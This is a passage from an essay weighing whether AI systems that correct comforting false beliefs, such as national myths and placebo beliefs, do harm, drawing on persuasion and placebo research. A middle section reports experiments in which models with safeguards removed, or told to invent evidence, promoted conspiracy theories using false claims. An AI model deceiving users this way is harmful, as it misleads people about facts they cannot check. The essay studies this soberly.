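The people who decide which truths to tell have interests too. Abizadeh gives the example of a history that presents Canada as a partnership between two founding nations, the French and the English, who agreed to form a bilingual state. Every sentence in it could be true, but as an account of who Canadians are, it leaves out the Aboriginal peoples whom the colonists drove off their land, and so makes the founding look far more consensual than it was. An AI company could similarly favour its friends without publishing anything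 false, by choosing which national stories its system fills in and which it leaves incomplete.

### Beliefs that cannot adjust

People who know why a practice works can tell when it is about to stop working. In the nineteenth century, the British navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice, and many people thought the acid protected sailors. This false belief did no harm until the navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which are just as sour but contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy, so few people noticed the difference until an Arctic expedition in the 1870s suffered a serious outbreak.

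False beliefs are corrected even more slowly when someone is protecting them. In 1918, with the United States at war, new laws allowed the government to imprison its critics, and newspapers kept their readers cheerful. When a deadly second wave of influenza struck that September, many papers repeated official assurances that people had no need to fear illness if they washed their hands and took other reasonable precautions. The pandemic killed at least 50 million people worldwide. Bok believes that free criticism of the government's response might have saved thousands of lives. Her estimate can't be tested, but the mistake persisted partly because the laws that protected morale also silenced people who could have said that conditions had changed.

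This argument applies to honest mistakes as much as to lies, which makes it the most relevant of the four to AI. It is weaker for beliefs about fixed events. If a country's founders broke their treaties in 1790, a flattering story about them won't become dangerous when the weather or the economy changes, unless somebody relies on it to settle a new dispute over the same land. Some false beliefs also remain useful when conditions change. The Naskapi hunters who use cracked bones to choose their route will keep going in fresh directions wherever the caribou go.

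Henrich would add that people who insist on knowing why a practice works may drop it before anyone finds out. But a practice can survive a true explanation. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have treated maize with lime (the mineral) or wood ash for thousands of years. Europeans adopted maize without this step, and many poor people who ate little else developed pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. In the twentieth century, scientists worked out that pellagra comes from a lack of niacin, a vitamin, and that the treatment makes the niacin in maize available to the body. Mexican cooks kept using lime after this explanation became available. It also allowed millers elsewhere to prevent pellagra by adding niacin to flour, a method they could not have learned from tradition.

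Rituals can also outlast literal belief. Abizadeh distinguishes myths that claim to be history from myths that people understand as stories, and points out that many Jews and Christians treat much of the Bible as stories without losing their religious identity. Under his argument, a democracy could promote national myths that people understand as stories.

This reply to Henrich has two gaps. Cooks followed the maize practice for centuries before anyone could explain it, and in that time a clever sceptic might have talked them out of it. An explanation can also weaken a practice that depends on obedience. If a valley looks promising but the bones point elsewhere, a hunter who believes in the bones will follow them, while one who knows that they only randomise his route may follow his hunch instead.

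### Consent to being deceived

Critics think it is wrong to deceive people for their own good, even when the lie succeeds, because those people have not agreed to it. A defender could answer that people might agree in advance to be deceived. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Perhaps a country could bind itself in a similar way.

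Abizadeh imagines a country that might want to falsify its own history. It has just won a war against an enemy bent on enslaving it, and then learns that many members of its minority group betrayed their fellow citizens under threat of death. The majority is bitter, and the minority is ashamed and resentful. Everyone agrees that hiding the betrayal would be best for future generations, so they vote to forge an alternative history and lock away the evidence.

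The difference, he argues, is that Ulysses restricted only what he could do. He knew about the ropes and why they were there. Citizens who voted to deceive themselves would have to forget the vote, because they could believe a Ministry of Myth only if they thought it was a Ministry of Truth. Their children would have to live with the forged history without ever having voted for it. The Pentagon ran into the same difficulty in February 2002, when newspapers reported that some of the stories its planned Office of Strategic Influence would place in foreign media might be false. Within about a week, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, closed the office, saying the reports had made its work impossible.

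Abizadeh concludes that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately protect false national history from criticism. This does not establish that citizens would cooperate better without the myths. He accepts that myths often survive criticism, and that liberal democracy might be unviable if it turned out to need false ones.

People can consent to ignorance more easily than to deception. A patient can tell her doctor how much she wants to know about her prognosis, and the doctor can respect this without lying. The harder cases are people who can no longer consent. In the research review *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society*, Le and Chopik cite evidence that carers who go along with a dementia patient's mistaken beliefs may reduce symptoms and the use of restraints, though they say more research is needed.

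Arguing from consent is also awkward for those who want AI to correct people's mistakes, because most people have not agreed to be corrected either. Someone who asks for a toast to the founders at a Fourth of July dinner has not asked for a list of broken treaties, whereas the woman with the sore knee invited the answer by asking about glucosamine.

### How honest conversations go

In *You can handle the truth* (2018), Emma Levine and Taya Cohen tested whether people misjudge the effects of honesty. In one set of experiments, they randomly assigned people to be honest, kind or conscious of how they communicated. Others only imagined doing so, which let the researchers compare expectations with what happened. The honest participants had to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days, according to Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*.

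In two laboratory experiments, participants talked with someone close to them in ways that people tend to avoid. In one, they honestly answered personal and potentially difficult questions, and in the other they gave honest negative feedback. According to UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think*, people in all the experiments found that honesty was more pleasant and brought them closer to others than they had expected. Levine and Cohen wrote that avoiding honesty "may be a mistake".

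This is good evidence that people exaggerate the dangers of honesty, but it doesn't show that honesty works better than a well-chosen lie. Suppose people expect an honest talk to score 3 out of 7 for pleasantness, but it scores 4.5. A tactful lie might have scored 5. Participants may also have forgiven bluntness more easily because they could blame the researchers for it. And the conversations were mostly about people's own feelings and one another's faults. Telling your sister that her business plan worries you is different from telling a stranger that his country's favourite story is false, because your sister's years of affection for you make the bad news easier to take.

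Le and Chopik reach a similar but more qualified conclusion. They report that honesty mostly goes with better relationships, and that there is little evidence for doctors' fear that the truth harms patients, though research on this is limited. But honesty that hurts people unnecessarily can damage relationships and well-being. Their examples are telling someone that you dislike their gift or that their cooking is bad, and they think a kind lie may have some value in such cases. A cook can do very little with the truth once dinner is served, whereas the woman with the sore knee can at least stop paying for pills.

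The review also reports that people punish someone who admits that lying is occasionally acceptable more than someone who always says that honesty is the best policy, even if the second person doesn't live up to it. Someone who follows Bok's procedure and justifies a lie in front of reasonable people may therefore lose more trust than someone who lies quietly, at least until the quiet lie is discovered.

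A false belief in a partner's honesty can be useful to a couple. Le and colleagues (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, found that relationships benefited when people saw their partners as honest, whether or not they were right. Correcting the belief could remove that benefit, but it could also let someone learn of a partner's hidden debts in time to close the joint account.

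## Does accurate AI dialogue change beliefs widely and lastingly?

AI can threaten a couple's trust or a nation's founding story only if people change their minds when an AI system corrects them. The evidence that they do comes mostly from experiments on conspiracy theories. These look like a hard test because psychologists had long suspected that such theories meet emotional needs, so believers would dismiss anything that contradicted them.

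### The 2024 experiments and their correction

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain what had convinced them. An AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then had a three-round conversation in which the model countered their specific reasons for believing, while others talked with it about something unrelated. Everyone rated the statement again afterward.

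The conversations reduced belief in the conspiracy theory being discussed by about 20%. The effect was still present two months later, and belief in conspiracy theories that weren't discussed also fell. A 20% fall takes someone from 80 to 64 on the scale, so a typical participant became less sure of the theory but still thought it more likely true than false.

In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the article and the analysis code had applied the rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a mistake in merging code had left extra rows in the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers with complete ratings from before and after the conversation, while the original article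 counted 2,190 believers. Belief still falls by about 20%, and the fall still lasts for two months.

The main finding seems to hold up. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. There is less evidence that the effect lasts. Only the first of the 2024 experiments included follow-ups. It had 748 participants after the corrected screening, and more than a fifth of those researchers tried to recontact did not complete the first follow-up. The follow-ups also covered only two months, while people believe stories they learned at school for decades.

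### Why the conversations work

Participants might have deferred to a machine because it seemed neutral, or been overwhelmed by the amount of text. To test these explanations, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026, *Just the Facts*) ran two more experiments with 2,193 American believers, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first used GPT-4 and the second used a newer model, GPT-5.2.

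| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
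| First | Participants rated the belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| First | AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them, which should have removed any appearance of neutrality, made no detectable difference to the fall in belief. Neither did calling the exchange a debate, which should have made it less friendly, or an instruction to be brief, which roughly halved the number of words. Two other versions checked the measurement. One left people's own evidence out of the statement they rated, which should have made the fall smaller if they had conceded only that this evidence was bad while still believing the theory. The other changed whether people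 first rated the belief before or after describing their evidence, which should have mattered if describing it had distorted those ratings. The fall was about the same in both versions.

A single message that answered the person's stated reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

Only removing the facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially. In this version, the model still stated that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims each, compared with about 13 in the other versions of the first experiment. A typical claim was that a rod along the top edge of the Apollo flag held it out, which explains why it seems to wave on the airless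 moon.

The experiments could have missed smaller influences. In the first one, removing a feature would have had to cut the effect by more than half to show up reliably. Trust in AI seems to contribute, since participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more, although belief also fell by about 11 points among people with fairly low trust. The instruction to avoid facts also removed citations and precise reasoning, so the result applies to that whole style of argument rather than to facts alone.

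Two of the smaller comparisons are relevant to shared beliefs. Among participants who said most of their friends and family agreed with the theory, the standard conversation reduced belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, compared with about 13 points for participants overall. Among those who called the theory very important to their view of the world, the difference was 9.8 points, compared with 14.7 for everyone else. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But a country's favourite stories are important to people and popular with their families, so correcting them might reduce belief somewhat less.

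### What mixed evidence should do

If AI persuades mainly through evidence, an accurate system should change minds most where the evidence is one-sided. The difference could be large under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. If someone is 80% sure of a claim and learns of evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up if the claim is false as if it is true, she should become only about 29% sure. If the evidence is only 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the claim is false, she should still be about 77% sure.

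The evidence that people landed on the moon is far stronger than ten to one. The evidence on glucosamine is much closer to the weak case, so an honest answer should barely reduce a modest belief in the pills, though it could well reduce a belief that they are highly effective. The arguments about free will are similarly inconclusive. By contrast, a few facts can settle whether the Liberty Bell rang on 4 July 1776.

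People also change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, the shift the rule would give for evidence only about twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. People who discount overwhelming evidence this heavily may hardly react to weak evidence. This is only a prediction, because the experiments dealt mainly with theories that the evidence clearly contradicts.

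### AI can use the same method to mislead

People can take false claims as evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to pick a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief started at about 55 on the scale, rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The public version of GPT-4o raised belief almost as much (11.9 points) as it lowered it (12.9).

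Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against, and more of the information in the arguments for them was new to participants. The novelty is unsurprising, since a model that is free to invent evidence can always offer something new. In the first experiment, more than a quarter of the claims the model made for the theories were plainly false.

The researchers then added an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". Arguing against the theories remained about as effective, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, about two thirds less than in the first experiment. Some of this decline came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory but failed to, often arguing against it once it began to present accurate facts. When the model did promote the theory,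 its effect was 64% of the ordinary model's.

A model that had to stick to accurate claims could still strengthen belief in these mostly false theories by paltering, for instance by stressing suspicious details without the context that explained them. But it was more than twice as good at removing belief in them as at strengthening it. Requiring accuracy therefore works against false beliefs, including useful ones.

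False beliefs that an AI system created may also be easy to undo. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants when the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. If one AI system told people a noble lie, a conversation with another might undo the resulting belief, though participants in the experiment had the advantage of being told they had been deceived.

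In the fourth experiment, the researchers let four leading models of the time invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed the instruction to promote a theory, raising belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. How far AI favours the truth therefore depends on how a company builds and instructs its model.

People in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, people's posts changed much less. The AI's arguments against a theory made people less willing to spread it even when their private belief did not fall.

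This matters for shared beliefs because they survive by repetition. A father who still half believes that the founders kept every treaty, but no longer feels sure enough to say so, will not pass the story on to his children. His silence may also lead his neighbours to think that fewer people believe it. Surveys of private belief could then underestimate how much correction weakens a national story. But people may be less hesitant to repeat a national story they doubt than a conspiracy theory, because repeating a legend about the Liberty Bell is less likely to damage their reputation.

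### People who cannot check the answer

Most people who ask an AI system a question never find out for certain whether the answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people still learn which systems to trust. Participants answered 30 questions, such as puzzles in physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

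When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants quickly learned which assistant to trust. They followed the reliable one 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were about equally persuasive.

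People usually get poor feedback on useful false beliefs. Arthritis pain comes and goes whatever the patient takes, and someone who asks about a treaty from the 1790s will never learn from experience whether the answer was right. So people may accept an AI system's corrections without being able to tell good from bad. If a system wrongly told them that a sound belief was a myth, many would probably believe that too.

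The experiment is also a reason for caution about *Just the Facts*, because flattering the listener was the tactic most closely associated with success. The two findings may differ because people had little invested in the puzzles and few facts to weigh, or because the two teams looked for different things in the conversations.

Paying people for correct answers makes them more careful, but they can still be misled. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a partner tried to influence them. People chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for that. With human persuaders, who were also paid for success, the figures were 85% and 35%. Some of the difference between right and wrong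 answers must come from what people already knew. Claude's influence also declined during the quiz, which suggests that people grow warier of an adviser that keeps misleading them.

Penn State researchers found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

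### Opinion moving back towards experts

In these experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue. The philosopher Dan Williams thinks ordinary use of chatbots will also change public opinion, even when nobody instructs them to debunk anything. His March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, argues that social media shifted influence from experts and established gatekeepers to everybody else, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

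According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too large for anyone to understand at first hand, so he wanted the bureaus to gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens and politicians.

According to another Hvylya article, Williams also builds on journalist Dylan Matthews's suggestion that language models are "epistemically converging", meaning that they bring people's views of reality closer together.

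If Williams is right, every chat about history or medicine works like a mild version of the debunking experiments. Useful false beliefs would then be at risk mainly where experts reject them, as historians reject the invented parts of national myths. Confidence in a sound bank would be less at risk, because economists do not reject it.

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reached a similar view later that month and supported it with data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans (Language Log, *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). UnHerd (2026) called his analysis "at best, questionable". Survey data alone cannot establish that chatbots change anyone's politics, because people who like expert opinion may also be more likely to use chatbots. To test this, an experiment would have to give some people a chatbot for several months and compare them with people who went without.

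Page (2026), by contrast, predicts in *Power to the laypeople!* that AI will weaken experts' authority. He gives the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and answered critics by pointing to his own credentials. Page and Williams could both be right, because a chatbot that laid out the trial results would help patients challenge Raoult and also bring them closer to what most of his colleagues thought. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is more sceptical about any large effect, arguing that most people will still follow little political news and that public opinion is hard to change durably.

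Williams himself notes that experts may be wrong and that opinion may become less diverse. A chatbot trained on Victorian medical opinion would have recommended limes as readily as lemons for scurvy. When opinion is uniform, people may also give up on the better option too soon, as Zollman's simulated doctors sometimes did. An AI system that reported how much experts disagree would reduce these risks, but its corrections would be less forceful.

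### Backfire and general suspicion

Corrections seldom seem to make false beliefs stronger, though for some years many people thought they could. In 2010 Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some American conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after they read a correction. If this "backfire effect" were common, AI corrections would probably do little to erode cherished myths. But Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and did not find the effect on any issue. The AI experiments had similar results. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell on average even among the participants who started out most certain.

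There is better evidence for a different side effect, which is that efforts to fight misinformation can also make people doubt true statements. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips on judging the news and media coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones.

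Correcting a false belief could therefore harm cooperation even if that belief was not useful. A citizen who learns that one heroic story was invented may start to doubt an accurate report that most of her neighbours pay their taxes. She would then lose a true belief that gave her a reason to pay her own.

It is not clear whether AI conversations make people more distrustful in general. They answer a particular belief with particular evidence, whereas a general warning about misinformation gives people a reason to doubt everything. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that trust in AI rose slightly even among people whose theory the AI had argued against, but this is weak evidence about their trust in newspapers or neighbours. The 2024 experiments found that belief in other conspiracy theories also fell. People may have become better at judging evidence, or more suspicious of any surprising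 claim. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the same people about true statements.

### From conspiracy theories to useful beliefs

No published trial appears to have used an AI system to correct a useful false belief and then measured whether people fared or behaved worse. Nearly all the experiments have targeted beliefs that tend to damage trust. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The conversations reduced confidence in those claims, most of all among the people who had been most convinced. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks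 conspiracy theories* that the researchers found a chatbot can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging.

Someone who stops believing that officials stole an election has less reason to distrust them. These corrections therefore probably help cooperation, if they affect it at all. The experiments are good evidence that AI can remove false beliefs, but they give no reason to think that doing so is harmful.

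Comforting beliefs might be harder to shift, since people may not want to lose them. They might also be easier to shift, since people who believe a patriotic story from a schoolbook may never have heard it challenged, while someone who believes the moon landing was faked has probably met someone who disagreed. However, *Just the Facts* found no detectable effect of having heard counterarguments before. Many people may also never ask an AI system about a belief that consoles them, such as one about God or a late husband's fidelity.

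The participants in these experiments had less choice than somebody at home, who can close the chat after the first unwelcome sentence. They were paid to take part in an online study and did not know when they signed up that it would concern conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* advertised its first experiment as taking 17.5 minutes. The samples were also more educated and less religious than Americans in general, although the effect did not vary reliably with either characteristic.

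Familiarity with AI may also weaken the effect. Across the four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who used AI frequently were harder to persuade in either direction. If using AI makes people more resistant, its influence could shrink as more people get used to it. But frequent users may have been harder to persuade before they started using AI.

Even if a useful belief were as easy to refute as a conspiracy theory, correcting it across a country would take a great many conversations. In the invented example of the flattering national story, AI systems talked a tenth of the remaining believers out of it each year. In the more successful of the two standard versions in *Just the Facts*, 23% of people who began on the believing side of the scale ended on the other side. At that rate, about 43% of the remaining believers would need to have such a conversation each year,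 and everyone persuaded would have to stay persuaded. Such conversations were rare in the Rutgers sample.

AI can also correct beliefs indirectly. A teacher who checks a lesson with an AI system may then correct a story for thirty children who never asked about it. Beliefs about treatments are more exposed to direct correction. People often ask about treatments when they are ill and worried, and when their expectations may affect how they feel.

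## Placebo effects and optimism

When an AI system truthfully tells a patient that her pills do very little, she may lose the relief that came from believing in them. Researchers have measured this relief in hundreds of trials and found it modest for most conditions. Some of it may persist even after patients learn the truth.

### How a dummy pill can relieve pain

*The neuroscience of placebo effects* (Wager and Atlas, 2015) defines placebo effects as benefits that come from the brain's response to the context of a treatment rather than from the drug. The context includes the doctor's manner, the label on the bottle and what the patient has heard from friends.

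Expectation can change how well even a real drug works. *Neurobiological and neurochemical mechanisms of placebo analgesia* describes an experiment in which researchers gave volunteers remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller, and applied heat to their skin. The drug relieved the pain considerably more when the volunteers knew the infusion had begun. When the researchers said they had stopped the infusion but secretly continued it, the relief almost vanished. An AI system that wrongly persuaded patients to distrust a good painkiller could therefore deprive them of much of its benefit.

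Relief can also come from conditioning, or learning an automatic response through repetition, as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell. In *Classical conditioning without verbal suggestions elicits placebo analgesia and nocebo hyperalgesia*, Bąbel, Bajcar and colleagues (2017) gave 42 volunteers electric shocks after an orange or blue light, without telling them what the colours meant. Volunteers who had learned to associate a colour with milder shocks later felt less pain after seeing it, and those who had learned to associate a colour with stronger shocks felt more.

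In laboratory experiments on pain, encouraging words alone produce an average placebo effect of 0.38 standard deviations, according to *Placebo effects on cutaneous pain and itch*. Words and conditioning together produce an effect of 0.59, or 0.41 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished.

People easily mistake natural recovery for a placebo effect. Suppose the woman with the sore knee has pain that drifts between 3 and 7 out of 10 and averages 5. She is most likely to buy glucosamine in a bad week, when the pain is at 7. Over the next month it will probably average about 5 again, whether or not she takes the pills. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, but she will credit the pills.

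To separate the placebo effect from improvement that would have happened anyway, researchers need a group of patients who get no treatment. If pain falls by 2 points in the untreated group and by 2.5 points among patients on placebo, the placebo effect is half a point. The American anaesthetist Henry Beecher did not make this comparison in *The Powerful Placebo* (1955), the paper that made the effect famous. He attributed all the improvement in patients on placebo to the placebo effect, which *Placebos in clinical care* criticises as a substantial overestimate. Even by that measure, only two of nine soldiers in one of the trials he cited got satisfactory pain relief from a placebo, while all nine soldiers on methadone did.

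Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche's Cochrane review, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, covers 202 trials that had an untreated group. The trials studied 60 conditions and were published up to early 2008. Researchers measured results on a scale in 158 of them.

| Outcome | Average benefit of placebo over no treatment (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All outcomes measured on a scale | 0.23 |
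| Outcomes that patients reported | 0.26 |
| Outcomes that observers reported | 0.13 |
| Pain | 0.28 |
| Nausea | 0.25 |
| Asthma (very uncertain) | 0.35 |
| Phobia (very uncertain) | 0.63 |

If patients' pain scores have a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, a benefit of 0.28 standard deviations is about 7 points. The other 44 trials counted how many people still had a problem at the end. Their average result implies that if 50 of 100 untreated patients still had the problem, 46 or 47 of 100 on placebo would too. For seven other conditions, including depression, insomnia and high blood pressure, the review found no clear effect, although the estimates were imprecise.

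The results behind these averages vary widely. Four similar acupuncture trials found an average effect on pain of 0.68, while three other pain trials found 0.13. A later review, *Placebo effects in low back pain*, found 0.52 for chronic back pain, though from only five studies. The woman's faith in her pills may therefore help her knee about as much as the glucosamine itself, which beat placebo by 0.36 at best.

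A belief that makes patients feel better can also be dangerous. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes a trial with 46 asthma patients. They reported 50% relief with the drug albuterol, 45% with a placebo inhaler and 21% with no treatment. But their results on a breathing test improved by 20% with the drug and by only about 7.5% with either the placebo or no treatment. A patient who felt almost as well on the placebo inhaler might not realise that she needed help, so correcting her belief would do her far more good than the comfort it took away.

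### Whether the relief needs a false belief

Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche found larger placebo effects in trials where researchers did not tell patients they might get a placebo, which suggests that some of the benefit depends on ignorance. But some patients improve even when they know they are taking a placebo.

Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, recruited 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. They gave 37 of them bottles labelled "placebo pills" and gave the other 43 no pills but equally friendly appointments. After three weeks, 59% of the placebo group said they had adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others. Most of those who answered a question about what was in the pills wrote "sugar", "flour" or "nothing", so they seem to have understood that the pills contained no drug.

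These patients also had reasons to expect relief. They had answered advertisements for a "novel mind-body management study", and a doctor or nurse spent about fifteen minutes telling them that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can respond to placebos automatically, that a positive attitude helps but is not necessary, and that taking the pills faithfully is critical. "Powerful" overstates an average benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation. An AI system that repeated this script to the woman with the sore knee would be honest about the pills but could lead her to overestimate placebos.

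Critics also object that an open-label trial cannot be blind. Patients know whether they received pills, and those with pills know that the researchers hope they will improve. Some may tick "slightly improved" out of politeness, and untreated patients may be disappointed. In Kaptchuk's trial, 29 of the 38 untreated patients who answered said they were not disappointed, but this does not rule out politeness among those given pills.

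Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, combined 60 trials with 4,648 participants and found that placebos had an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations even when people knew they were receiving them. The benefit was 0.47 for patients and 0.29 for people who were mostly healthy. It was 0.39 for outcomes that participants reported themselves, but only 0.09, and not clearly different from zero, for objective outcomes such as wound healing or test performance.

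Fendel and colleagues relaxed the usual rules for judging bias because otherwise every trial would have counted as high-risk. They argue that knowing about the treatment is part of how an open placebo works, so researchers cannot remove that knowledge without removing the effect. This is reasonable, but it means that researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire whether patients felt relief or were being polite. The objective results don't settle the matter either, because pain is a feeling that no blood test can measure.

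Seven comparisons partly avoid the problem by giving the control group the same spray or pill with a neutral explanation, such as a technical reason for using it. Open placebos still did better, by 0.50 standard deviations. People in the control group had no reason to feel left out, but they also had no reason to think anyone wanted them to report an improvement.

What people are told about the placebo seems to matter too. The effect was 0.38 in trials that encouraged people to expect a benefit and 0.11 in trials that did not, but so few trials were of the second kind that the difference could be due to chance. The estimates have shrunk as evidence has accumulated. Two earlier reviews put the effect for patients at 0.88 and 0.72. Most of the trials were small and lasted days or weeks.

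In a longer trial, Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues gave migraine patients open placebos for three months alongside their usual care (*Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine*, 2025). These patients had no fewer headache days than those who received only usual care, but they reported less disability from pain and a better quality of life.

Open-label trials test whether a placebo can start to work when people know it is a placebo. The woman with the sore knee already believes in her pills, so it matters more to her whether relief lasts after someone corrects that belief. Schafer, Colloca and Wager (2015), in *Conditioned Placebo Analgesia Persists When Subjects Know They Are Receiving a Placebo*, tested this with 40 volunteers and a blue cream. They told the volunteers that the cream was a painkiller, then made it seem to work by secretly turning down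 the heat on their arms whenever it was used. Half the volunteers had one training session and half had four, on separate days.

The researchers then told the volunteers that they had secretly lowered the heat, and they made a fresh batch of the cream by stirring food colouring into plain petroleum jelly. Volunteers had expected the blue cream to give 40 to 53 points more relief, out of 100, than a plain cream, but afterward they expected only about 5 points more. After the explanation, those with one day of training got no measurable relief from the cream, but those with four days still felt less pain with it.

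The study was small, the researcher who ran the sessions knew which group each person was in, and the training relied on deception. It also used brief pain from heat, and relief came within minutes of each application. A glucosamine user can rarely link relief to treatment so clearly, because her knee gets better and worse over weeks. If conditioning explains any of her relief, she might keep some of it after an honest answer. But nobody should promise her that, and an AI system could instead suggest exercise, which does not depend on deception.

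### When true warnings cause symptoms

People can also feel worse because they expect a treatment to hurt them, which is called the nocebo effect. *Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education* (Görner, Spotts and Geers, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 130 experiments that found an average nocebo effect of 0.52 standard deviations. If the expectation came from an accurate warning, then true information made someone feel ill. This is the clearest case of the harm that defenders of useful false beliefs fear.

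Some experiments vary the warning itself. According to *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, men with enlarged prostates reported reduced semen volume more often if researchers had told them about possible sexual side effects. But reports of side effects did not clearly increase when researchers gave people with back pain more alarming information about acupuncture. More reports do not always mean more harm, since a warning can also help people notice a real change.

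The SAMSON trial measured how much expectation contributes to the side effects people report from statins. These drugs lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but many people stop taking them because of aches and tiredness. The trial, reported in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021), recruited 60 people who had stopped for this reason. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month. Four contained a statin, four contained identical dummy pills and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms every day from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable).

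The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. To work out how much of the extra discomfort also occurred on dummy pills, Howard and colleagues divided the increase on placebo by the increase on statins:

(15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 ÷ 8.3 = 0.89

They report 0.90, presumably because they used unrounded scores. About nine tenths of the symptoms these people had while taking statin tablets also appeared when the tablets contained no statin. The symptoms were real and sometimes unbearable. They led 26 people to stop a statin month early and 23 to stop a placebo month early.

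Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate a ratio for each person and average the results, but this gave 2.2, with a margin of error from about −62 to 67. The method fails when someone feels much the same with and without statins. For example, a person who scored 10 without tablets, 12 on placebo and 10.5 on statins would have a ratio of 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4, from which we can learn almost nothing about statins. Pooling everyone's scores first avoids this problem. Changing a calculation after seeing the data always deserves some suspicion, but here the three average scores support the same conclusion without any ratio.

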